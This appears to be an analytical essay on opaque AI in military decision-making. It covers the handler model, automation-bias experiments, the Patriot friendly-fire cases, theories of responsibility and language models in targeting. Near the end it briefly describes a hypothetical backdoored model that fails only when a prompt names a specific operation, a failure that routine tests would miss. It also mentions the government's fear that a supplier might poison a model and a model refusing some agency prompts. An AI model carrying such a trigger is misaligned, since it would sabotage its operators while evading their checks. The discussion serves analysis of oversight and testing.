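Soldiers already work with partners whose reasoning they cannot inspect. A dog handler, for example, learns over months of training when the dog is likely to misbehave. If a commander could learn in the same way when a drone's classifier tends to be wrong, its opacity would do much less harm. The philosopher Nathan Wood has developed this idea in three papers, one with Andrew Rebera.

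### Who needs an explanation?

The International Committee of the Red Cross and the Pentagon both treat explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI. In 2024 Wood argued that explanations are much more useful to engineers designing a system or diagnosing a fault than to the soldiers who use the system. When a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. Explaining its behaviour beforehand is also difficult, because a full list of what might affect its decisions would be too long to use, and a short list could leave out the factor that mattered.

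A human supervisor can read explanations, but a short one may omit the cause of an error, and soldiers in combat rarely have time to read a long one. Wood also worries that armies will treat explainability as a formality and conclude that anyone with general training can operate any system that provides explanations.

The argument assumes that developers act in good faith, set a weapon to hold fire when in doubt, and test it until it is generally predictable. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because the near-perfect scores of Shaya's radar network in familiar scenes would have misled a soldier about to use it somewhere new. The point about time applies only to fast decisions. A commander with an hour to spare could look at a heat map, see that it highlighted the tracks in the snow, and send a patrol to check the lorry.

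### Handlers and dogs

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers think of themselves as handlers of opaque systems, not as users. His main premise is that people can learn to anticipate a partner's behaviour through familiarity, without knowing what causes it. In the 2024 article, Wood describes six kinds of sniff that he can tell apart in his dog Buddy, including one for when Buddy knows there is food nearby and another for when Buddy only hopes there is. A stranger who had learned that the first kind is "faster" would not know what to compare it with.

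Handlers would start working with a system while engineers were still training it. They would see its data and its mistakes, and try to trick it themselves. Later they would decide when it was safe to use, help technicians find faults, and have a say in retraining. This is the most useful part of Wood's proposal, because a handler who spends a week fooling the classifier with hay and tarpaulins sees more of its mistakes than a commander might see in a year.

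Wood concedes in a footnote that familiarity may produce trust without making people better at prediction, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge. The concession is serious because a handler who trusts a system more but predicts it no better is more dangerous than someone unfamiliar with it. Wood also notes that a machine's fault, unlike a dog's mistake, can spread through a network to many weapons at once and may come from bad data rather than fear. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines. One soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

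A nervous dog usually looks nervous, but the classifier can show a steady "military truck, 95%" whether it is relying on the truck or on tracks in the snow. A handler might notice a label flickering between frames, but a consistent mistake gives no such sign. Handlers can pool their experience more easily with classifiers than with dogs, because copies of a classifier are identical and one handler's discovery about hay is immediately useful to all the others.

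### Judgement as a limited supply

Wood and Rebera start from a default of not using opaque systems. They regard judgement as a limited resource, which fatigue and stress use up. In their view, a commander should hand a task to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgement before making all her important decisions, and if neither conventional software nor other people can take over enough of the work.

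In their example, a commander can cope with an enemy build-up unless the enemy opens another front. If that happens, she might let an opaque system sort surveillance data, or let it fire, but only at incoming missiles and drones. They picture judgement as a meter running from 100 down to 0. A commander who has delegated tasks should finish the day close to zero. If she has much left, she delegated too much.

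The default is sensible because it requires a reason for using the system, but the exception applies when the commander is close to exhaustion and least likely to notice a wrong label. If she ends the day with almost no capacity left, she also can't deal with a surprise attack at midnight. Nobody can measure how much capacity she has left, and Wood and Rebera accept that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may distort a commander's view of the limits a system needs. They want superiors to take the decision away from anyone who lacks the judgement to make it. It would also help if commanders decided while rested which tasks they would hand over, and at what workload.

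### Too much trust and too little

A commander overtrusts the classifier by accepting its labels more often than its accuracy justifies, and undertrusts it by rejecting them too often. Researchers call undertrust algorithm aversion. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability.

Training operators improves on blind acceptance only if it teaches them which labels to doubt. Knowing the classifier's average accuracy is not enough. If a classifier labels 100 vehicles as either "military" or "civilian" and gets 90 right, a commander who accepts every label makes 10 mistakes. Another commander, who knows that a tenth of the labels are wrong, rejects ten at random and assumes the opposite for each. On average, nine of the rejected labels were right and nine of the accepted ones are wrong, so this commander makes 18 mistakes.

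Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether a crew trusted a system too much or too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Wood cites this as a case of overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, combined with a poor interface. But Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. Wood's account suggests training crews to question the system more, whereas the other account suggests the opposite.

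### How cadets responded to wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues also ran an experiment comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young members of the public from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

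In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

The result is encouraging, but it does not show that military training made the difference, because the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. The public also scored only 52% during practice, close to chance, while the cadets scored 77%, so the public had more reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this effect.

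Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. These figures are weak evidence about distrust. The cadets' figure comes from 229 rejections in 516 rounds, but the advice was right in only about half of those rounds. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets refused almost nine in ten correct answers. More likely, the count includes rounds in which they had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

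Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when told it was still being tested (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. Relying on such descriptions is a good habit if they are accurate, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one.

Real systems may produce more automation bias than the experiment did. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, and an army would not field a classifier that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

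A little knowledge of AI may also increase reliance on it. The public sample came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). People with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points. These figures include changes for the better, so they measure reliance, not error. Still, an army that gives soldiers a one-day introduction to AI should check whether they follow wrong advice more often afterwards.

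There is less evidence on whether explanations help people catch errors. According to another review that Kahn and colleagues cite, simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Prompting people to verify the output independently works better. Wood now accepts that explanations might help an experienced handler or might create a false sense of security, and that only research comparing real teams with and without explanations can settle the question.

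### Two aircraft in 2003

The American Patriot air defence system shows what can happen when trained operators cannot judge a machine's output. In 2003, its classification rules were ordinary code that engineers could read.

On 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment signalled the object for identification and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

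The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) identifies several causes. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that a descending aircraft could match them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for another identification signal, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The army had trained the battery's crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

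Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this precaution failed. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused the system to fire. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. Its pilot, Lt. Nathan White, died on 2 April, according to The Register (2004).

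Software that engineers can read is therefore no protection if the crew doesn't know how it behaves. But the Tornado case suggests that Wood underrates explanations for users. If the screen had shown "descending towards you, no identification reply", someone might have realised that a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter would look the same. The crew could also have used knowledge from outside the system. The coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft was its own, as the former Pentagon test chief Philip Coyle points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

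Blaming only the crews would be unfair. Hawley, who had warned about such problems in a 1992 working paper, thinks the crews did what they were trained to do. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the accidents to how the military buys and develops software. Both explanations can be true, because better training cannot fully compensate for overly broad rules or a confusing automatic mode.

The army later taught crews that Patriot could be wrong and showed them how to query its classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient. Similar incidents kept happening in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

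### What a handler needs

To develop a reliable feel for a system, a handler needs frequent feedback, stable behaviour and enough time to act on a doubt.

Operators get little feedback about a good system's mistakes because the mistakes are rare. Suppose 200 civilian lorries use a road each day, and patrols check one label in ten. If the classifier mislabels 1% of the lorries, the handler learns of a mistake about every five days. If it mislabels 0.1%, the wait is about 50 days. A Patriot crew may wait years for a real attack. The general who asked for Hawley's review described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley recommends training with difficult cases, which can supply some of the missing experience, but only for cases the trainers think of.

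If developers retrain a model every few weeks, a handler's knowledge of it can soon be out of date. Engineers could run the old and new versions on the same pictures and show the handler every label that changed. This would be quick and would not require interpreting the weights, but it would miss changes on pictures that were not in the test.

Military uses differ greatly in how well they meet these needs:

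| Use | Feedback | Stability | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting when an engine part will fail | A mechanic inspects the part | Good until the engine or model changes | Days |
| Labelling vehicles on a quiet road | Patrols check some labels | Good until the weather or enemy changes | Often hours |
| Shooting down missiles | Real attacks are rare | The software may be stable, but attacks vary | A minute or less |
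| Proposing many targets a day | Slow and often unreliable | Changes with the enemy | Minutes |
| Advising a leader on going to war | Almost none | Each crisis is different | Hours or days |

The handler model suits maintenance and routine surveillance best. It is least convincing for rapid targeting, where a mistake can kill many people. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the American war against Iran, the Maven Smart System gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. An officer who has to review 100 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each, which may be too little time to investigate even a well-founded doubt.

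People can stay alert around dangerous technology for years. Hawley cites nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, where crews keep looking for small errors before they grow. Patriot units did not meet that standard, and Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance from someone who mostly watches a machine work correctly.

### Testing the operator and the machine together

Human-centred testing treats the operator as part of the system. Testers give commanders recorded scenes with known answers, under the same screens, workload and time limits as in service. They compare the commander alone, the classifier alone and the two together, and count how often the commander accepts a wrong label or rejects a right one.

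Suppose the classifier mislabels 10 of 100 vehicles. The commander catches two of those mistakes but also overrules four correct labels. Together they make 12 mistakes, two more than the classifier alone. Testing the classifier alone would not reveal this, and neither would asking commanders whether they trust it. The army might still want the commander there if the two mistakes caught would have killed civilians and the four new ones only let trucks pass. Testers should therefore record the type of each mistake as well as the total.

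The same method can test whether explanations help. Only half the commanders would see heat maps, but all of them would rate their confidence. If the heat maps raised confidence but did not help commanders catch more wrong labels, the army should leave the heat maps off the screen.

These tests can also measure what share of wrong labels commanders catch, a number missing from the drone's assurance case. The 1% limit on mislabelled civilian lorries assumed that the commander would catch nine wrong labels in ten. If tests show that commanders catch only half, the limit drops to 0.2%, and the classifier, which mislabelled 0.6% of lorries in its own test, would fail.

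Measuring how often commanders catch wrong labels is difficult when wrong labels are rare. At an error rate of 0.6%, testers need 10,000 scenes to get about 60 wrong labels, and reviewing that many scenes at ten seconds each would take nearly 28 hours. Testers could add wrong labels on purpose, but commanders who see many mistakes become more suspicious than they would be in service. A better option is to divide the scenes among many commanders and hide a few known mistakes in their routine surveillance training, where nobody can fire on a label.

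## Who is responsible for an output that nobody can explain?

Even a well-trained commander will sometimes act on a wrong label. Suppose the drone films a bus on the valley road. The classifier has no label for buses, so the best available label is "civilian truck", but the screen shows "military truck, 95%". The video is blurred and no patrol is near. The commander orders a strike, and twenty passengers die. Engineers can reproduce the wrong label, but they cannot find out why the classifier produced it.

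### Cause, duty, liability and blame

People who ask who was responsible for these deaths may mean four things. They may be asking what caused them, and the causes include the label, the commander's order, the missile and perhaps dust on the camera lens. They may be asking whose duty it was to prevent the mistake. A tester whose job is to try the classifier on buses has that duty even if the drone never encounters a bus.

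Legal liability concerns whom a court can punish or order to pay. A state may owe the families compensation even if nobody acted wrongly. Criminal courts usually require proof of a guilty state of mind, so a commander who mistook the bus for an army truck would be hard to convict of a war crime. Blame depends on whether someone did wrong without a good excuse. Someone who couldn't have known better has a good excuse, and opaque systems put people in that position more often.

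### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. An ordinary machine's manual gives the operator this control by stating how the machine will behave. The operator answers for the results if the machine behaves as stated, and the manufacturer does if it does not.
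3. Neither of them can predict what a learning machine will do.
4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

Opacity supports the third step. Matthias considers it especially important that engineers cannot look up what a neural network has not learned, such as what a bus looks like.

But many of Matthias's examples are machines that keep learning while in use, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in a building. The drone's weights are frozen, so its developers could have tested the exact version that misread the bus, and might have found the mistake.

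In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues against autonomous weapons on the ground that it is wrong to fight with a weapon if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. In his view, the programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it made choices they could not predict. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chose its own target, because the order did not determine that choice. Nobody can hold the machine responsible either, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished.

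Sparrow's example is a weapon that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. The classifier has no such reasons, and its mistake is more like an artillery shell landing off target. Sparrow accepts that a commander who fires artillery takes that risk and remains responsible, and that the same may be true of weapons that are merely unpredictable. Sparrow's argument therefore does not show that the drone's commander is free of responsibility.

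Sparrow also describes a pilot who relies on AI to identify hostile aircraft, and asks whether the pilot is responsible if the information is wrong. The commander who struck the bus was in much the same position. The commander had full control over the strike, because no missile would have been fired without the order, but could not have known that the label was wrong. When people act on opaque advice, the responsibility gap comes more from a lack of knowledge than from a lack of control.

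### Somebody chose to use it

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies that a commander can be responsible for a risk without controlling exactly what happens. On Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would occur in all relevantly similar situations where the commander gives a certain order, and in none where the commander does not. If the drone selects its own targets, the commander does not control whether it hits this bus, because on a slightly different day the same order might have led to another target or to none. But the commander controls whether the drone is out looking for targets, and so whether people on the road face the risk.

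Himmelreich compares this to a killer who operates a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer does not control which captive dies but is clearly responsible. In another example, a mountain rescue commander orders a risky rescue, and both the climber and a ranger die. The commander has to answer for the decision but may not deserve blame.

The official who approved the classifier for the valley likewise has to answer for exposing bus passengers to it. If the official knew that buses used the road and that the testers had tried only lorries, blame is easy to justify. If the testers had also tried 3,000 buses and the classifier had made no mistakes, the official would still have to explain taking the risk, but it would be much less clear that the official did anything wrong. Himmelreich treats knowledge as a separate condition for responsibility that the commander might not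 meet. The reply deals well with missing control but does not resolve the part of the gap that opacity creates.

### Answering for minds that nobody can read

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, yet commanders answer for them. A US Navy captain who is asleep when the crew negligently causes a collision still loses command, because it was the captain's job to build a crew that could act responsibly without supervision. Filler concludes that any accountability gap around AI results from an institution's choice or negligence and is not inherent in the technology.

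If a human lookout had called the bus an army truck, the commander would still have had to answer for the strike. But investigators could have questioned the lookout and perhaps learned that he had been awake for thirty hours. He might also have deserved some of the blame, whereas the classifier cannot be blamed. Criminal law has a similar difficulty, because a court can convict commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a classifier cannot commit a crime.

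The comparison with subordinates is therefore more useful for establishing duties than for assigning blame. An army may have good reason to remove a commander after a disaster, even one with a reasonable excuse.

Filler also argues that commanders must be able to reasonably foresee a weapon's effects, so they should not use a system they cannot reliably understand in the setting where they plan to use it. A commander who says "I couldn't have known what it would do" is then admitting that they should not have used it. This argument is persuasive when nobody had tested the classifier on buses. It is less persuasive after 3,000 successful tests, because no commander can foresee every effect of any weapon, and Filler does not specify how much foresight is enough.

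### Dividing the duties

*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) proposes an answer based on how responsibility for bridges is divided. Public authorities decide how reliable a bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If a seven-ton lorry breaks a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is responsible. If a flood that comes once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, there may be nobody to blame.

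Suppose the army allows the classifier to mistake at most one bus in 1,000 for a military truck. Assaad and Hepworth's assignments would put names to the duties, and blame for the June strike would depend on what investigators found:

| Finding | Who is likely to deserve blame |
|---|---|
| The army had set no limit for buses | The officials who set the requirements |
| The classifier got one bus in 50 wrong, and its developers had skipped the tests | The developers |
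| The commander used it outside the approved valley | The commander |
| It met a reasonable limit and everyone followed the rules | Possibly nobody |

Simpson and Müller accept the last row. They think such deaths can be permissible if the weapon exposes civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and if that risk is as low as technologically feasible. The precautions must also be justifiable to each person at risk. Suppose soldiers without the classifier would wrongly attack 10 of 10,000 lorries and 1 of 1,000 buses, while soldiers with it would wrongly attack 2 lorries and 5 buses. The classifier would reduce wrongful attacks from 11 to 7, but the army could hardly justify it to the bus passengers, whose risk would be five times as high.

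Matthias had already objected that a success rate does not rule out errors and so cannot settle who is responsible, but Simpson and Müller have the better argument. If a malaria drug should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000, whether it meets that standard depends on the rate among all patients, not on whether a single patient hallucinates. Similarly, an error rate cannot explain why the classifier misread this bus, but it can help show whether the army was entitled to take the risk, provided that the rate is the same on the road as in tests.

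### The people between developer and commander

When a system fails, people commonly blame "design faults" or "user error", as Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) observe in a preprint about AI in decisions to go to war. The published article, *Integrators at war* (2026), examines integrators, whom both explanations leave out. Integrators, who include project managers, lawyers, interface designers and systems engineers, fit a system into an organisation's existing equipment and procedures and help developers and users understand each other.

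Good technology can fail when it is poorly integrated. In 1942 the Japanese navy repeatedly used the same codeword for Midway, which helped American codebreakers discover its plan to attack the island. Müller and colleagues think better integration, including better training for users, might have prevented this.

The bus strike could have a similar cause. Suppose the developers wrote on page 40 of a technical report that the training pictures contained no buses. An integrator then connected the classifier to the commander's map, which had room only for a label and a percentage. The developers disclosed the limitation and the commander used the map according to training, but the integrator failed in its duty to make sure that the warning reached the commander.

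Whether the integrator deserves blame also depends on how much power they had. Müller and colleagues warn that integrators may keep quiet about problems because the users outrank them, and that powerful users can overrule them or dismiss outside consultants. An integrator who asked for a warning on the map and was overruled by a general is hard to blame. The article recommends involving integrators before anyone builds the model, and lists ten areas for them to cover, including documentation, feedback and emergency plans. It gives reasons for these proposals but does not measure whether they prevent mistakes.

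### Advice that is valuable because it is surprising

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game baffled expert commentators but helped it win. The program had calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects armies to want it from software that recommends plans.

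An opaque AI system might recommend sending a tank into a town where officers would normally send infantry. The commander cannot judge this advice by accepted military principles, because it contradicts them. The commander can rely only on the system's general reliability, which is mainly the responsibility of the people who develop, buy and approve it. Simpson therefore argues that a commander who uses the system as instructed deserves neither blame if the plan fails nor praise if it succeeds. In Simpson's view, responsibility moves to the officials and institutions that authorise and regulate the system, even when its advice is unsurprising.

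Filler takes nearly the opposite view, that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically no different from ordering fire on an unverified report. Which view is right about the bus depends on what the commander could have checked. If a patrol could have reached the road within an hour and nothing was urgent, the commander should have waited. If the army had taught its commanders to act on any label with confidence above 90 percent, and this commander had a minute to decide, more of the blame belongs to whoever wrote that rule.

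Simpson's proposal also depends on the institutions knowing how reliable the system is. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the program, learned from 4.9 million games against itself, with fixed rules and a clear result each time. An army cannot fight millions of real battles to test its software, and Simpson acknowledges that training differs from fighting a real enemy who adapts.

Valuing surprise can also lead commanders to trust errors. A commander ought to be suspicious when the system labels something shaped like a bus "military truck", but one who has learned that the system's strangest outputs can be its best may conclude that it has identified a disguised truck.

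### What a legal reviewer has to foresee

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review every new weapon, means or method of warfare. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Müller and colleagues write that the same rules should arguably cover AI that advises on going to war, which suggests that a classifier advising on strikes may need a review too.

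The law prohibits indiscriminate weapons and attacks, so the reviewer has to foresee what the weapon is likely to hit and whether soldiers can limit its effects. For an armed version of the drone, this includes how often it would fire on buses and whether a commander could keep it away from them. The reviewer does not have to know why a neural network produces each label.

Müller and colleagues think nobody can answer the Article 36 question conclusively for AI, because nobody can fully determine in advance how it will behave. This is a serious problem for an approval that covers all circumstances. A reviewer can also answer more narrowly, for example by approving the drone for a desert road closed to civilians and rejecting it for the valley. Opacity makes even a narrow answer harder, because the reviewer may not know which differences between two roads affect the classifier.

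The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants new rules for autonomous weapons but not a ban on all of them, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. Since 2021 it has recommended banning unpredictable ones and those that target people. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) lists recommended limits for the rest, including on their targets and the area and duration of their use.

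Whether a ban on unpredictable weapons would cover opaque AI depends on how it defines "unpredictable." JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes weapons whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force, a description that, taken literally, could include artillery. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports more precise draft wording, which would prohibit autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. An opaque drone could pass this test if its error rate were well established and its users kept it to suitable roads. But the draft also requires explainability, and the drone might fail that requirement if states read it strictly.

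The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to civilian use before the strike. Even a classifier that recognised every bus could not detect that the soldiers had left. But the restriction would not have protected the passengers in June, because the classifier misclassified their bus as a military truck.

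### What the records can settle

Good records can show who approved what and what each person knew, as with the officer who extended the drone's use into winter. Filler regards such records as evidence for holding people to account, not a substitute for doing so.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the records show that everyone did their job. The classifier made no mistakes when testers tried it on 3,000 buses, the integrator passed on every known limitation, and the commander followed the rules. People must then judge whether it was reasonable to approve a classifier with faults that nobody could find. That depends on how much unknown risk an army may impose on people in buses, which nobody can determine from logs.

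Hindsight makes it even harder to judge fairly. If engineers eventually find that luggage under a tarpaulin on the roof caused the wrong label, a test with tarpaulins will seem obvious, although the testers could have tried thousands of other things. Before it fields the classifier, an army can record which tests it considered and left out, and what evidence it decided was enough. Investigators could then judge whether that standard was too low, and they would know who set it.

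## Do general-purpose language models change the answer?

The drone's classifier can return only three labels. Suppose the army adds a language model that lets the commander's staff type questions about the map, patrol reports and radio intercepts and get answers in ordinary sentences. Language models are the best-known general-purpose models, which developers train for many tasks and then adapt to particular ones.

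A language model scores every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text, and turns the scores into percentages much as the classifier does. The program then picks one of these words or pieces, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model is opaque for the same reason as the classifier, but it also makes several engineering steps harder.

### Which engineering steps become harder

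The first difficulty is writing the specification. Engineers could list the classifier's possible wrong outputs, but they can't do that for a model that can produce any text, and no one can test a requirement like "answer the staff's questions". They can write a testable specification by narrowing the job, for example to "summarise patrol reports of up to two pages and include every mention of civilians". But the test results then apply only to that job, and an officer who types a different kind of question is using the model outside its operating envelope, probably without noticing.

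If the company keeps its training data private, the data checks that are central to EASA's learning assurance become impossible. The army also can't tell whether the model was trained on the army's test questions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, cites White House guidance that agencies should test with data that the vendor cannot access and that closely resemble the data the system will handle in use. The army also gets behaviour that the company chose for other customers. In 2025 a version of Claude for the general public refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

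Frequent replacement makes it hard to keep up with retesting. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that generative models "change constantly". More precisely, the district court found that a deployed Claude model stays fixed, and that Anthropic trains a new model to replace it completely. Suppose a tester needs 20 minutes to compare one summary with the reports behind it. To support a claim that fewer than one summary in 1,000 is bad, testers must check 3,000 summaries, which takes 1,000 hours for each model. If eight suppliers each release a model every three months, the army needs 32,000 hours a year, or about 18 full-time testers, for this one job. The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release.

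Fluent answers make it harder for people to catch a model's errors. Testers could compare the classifier's percentage with its record, but a language model's percentages concern the next piece of text, not whether the finished sentence is true. "Twelve lorries at the bridge" looks the same on the screen whether the model took it from a patrol report or made it up. Kane and Chaudhry warn that people tend to defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those models are now old, but the wide range is a good reason to measure each model on the army's own task.

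Company secrecy makes independent verification and accident investigation harder. Even if the model runs on a military network, the contract may forbid the army's engineers to examine its weights, and the company may withhold its test results. An investigator who repeats a question may also get a different answer, unless the system has saved the exact model version, the settings and the model's full input.

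### Drafting, summarising and ranking targets

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Kane and Chaudhry, citing a Washington Post report, write that US Central Command used it through Palantir's Maven Smart System in the 2026 campaign against Iran to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. They put the total at 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Fox News reported that the military confirmed using advanced AI tools in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions.

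The number of targets measures speed, not accuracy. It also doesn't separate Claude's contribution from the rest of Maven's, which matters because a language model can do very different jobs within the same system.

If the model drafts a leave roster for the commander's staff, a mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone, and the officer who signs the roster can read all of it. Under MIL-STD-882E, this counts as software with no bearing on safety.

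Summarising is riskier. Suppose the model condenses forty patrol reports into one page and leaves out a sentence about refugees who have started using the valley road. Every sentence on the page may be correct. The army could make the model link each sentence to its source, which would help the commander catch invented facts but not omissions. To find the missing sentence, somebody would have to read all forty reports, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

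Ranking targets is harder still to test, because people often don't agree on the right order. The ranking also determines which targets get human attention. If the model lists 200 vehicles and the staff have time to investigate 20, a farmer's lorry in fifth place gets a check that might save the driver. But hurried staff may treat a high rank as evidence that the vehicle is military. The model then has much the same role as the classifier has when advising the commander, and engineers should rate it at least as strictly.

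Users can easily move from asking a general-purpose language model for summaries to asking it for targeting advice. An officer may ask for a summary of the day's vehicle sightings and then add, "Which should we hit first?" Nobody has installed new software, so a safety process that reviews only new software would miss this change in use.

### A supplier that sets limits

Anthropic's contract terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. As worded, these limits would not stop a person from using Claude's ranking to choose a target. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing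 law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March.

Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare resembles the operating envelope that any supplier of safety-critical equipment would state. "All lawful uses" is not an operating envelope, because a use can be lawful but untested. The Pentagon still had a reasonable point about who should decide, because under MIL-STD-882E a government official accepts the remaining risk and the supplier has no veto. Anthropic's limit on surveillance was also partly a political judgement, which test results could not settle.

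Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the military would have to operate a "black box controlled by a hostile party". In the California case, the government later stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in military use. Anthropic had submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot see the military's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a deployed model. According to the same evidence, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government's remaining concern was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

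In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found no basis for suspecting that the company planned sabotage, and noted that the government had conceded Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a different law (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the law covered deception, not a supplier's open enforcement of its contract. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open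 in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, one of the majority judges described the worry that "the model is still unpredictable". Testing each version only partly reduces this worry. Tests would quickly expose a model that often refuses orders or gives poor answers, but they would probably miss one trained to fail only when a prompt names a particular operation, because 3,000 ordinary prompts would not include that name. An opaque model from any supplier could have this flaw, so replacing Anthropic does not remove the problem.

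On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, by Kane and Chaudhry's count, though the news headline they link to mentions seven firms. With several suppliers, the military can compare answers from different models and manage if one company withdraws. But it also has several times as many models to test, and Kane and Chaudhry write that it has not expanded its testing staff and facilities to match.

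### Would the old rules say no?

The established processes have looked incomplete so far, but Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the processes work and that people are trying to avoid the result. They say that under long-established safety principles, many AI systems would be judged too unsafe and insecure for military use, and that the armed forces should accept that conclusion.

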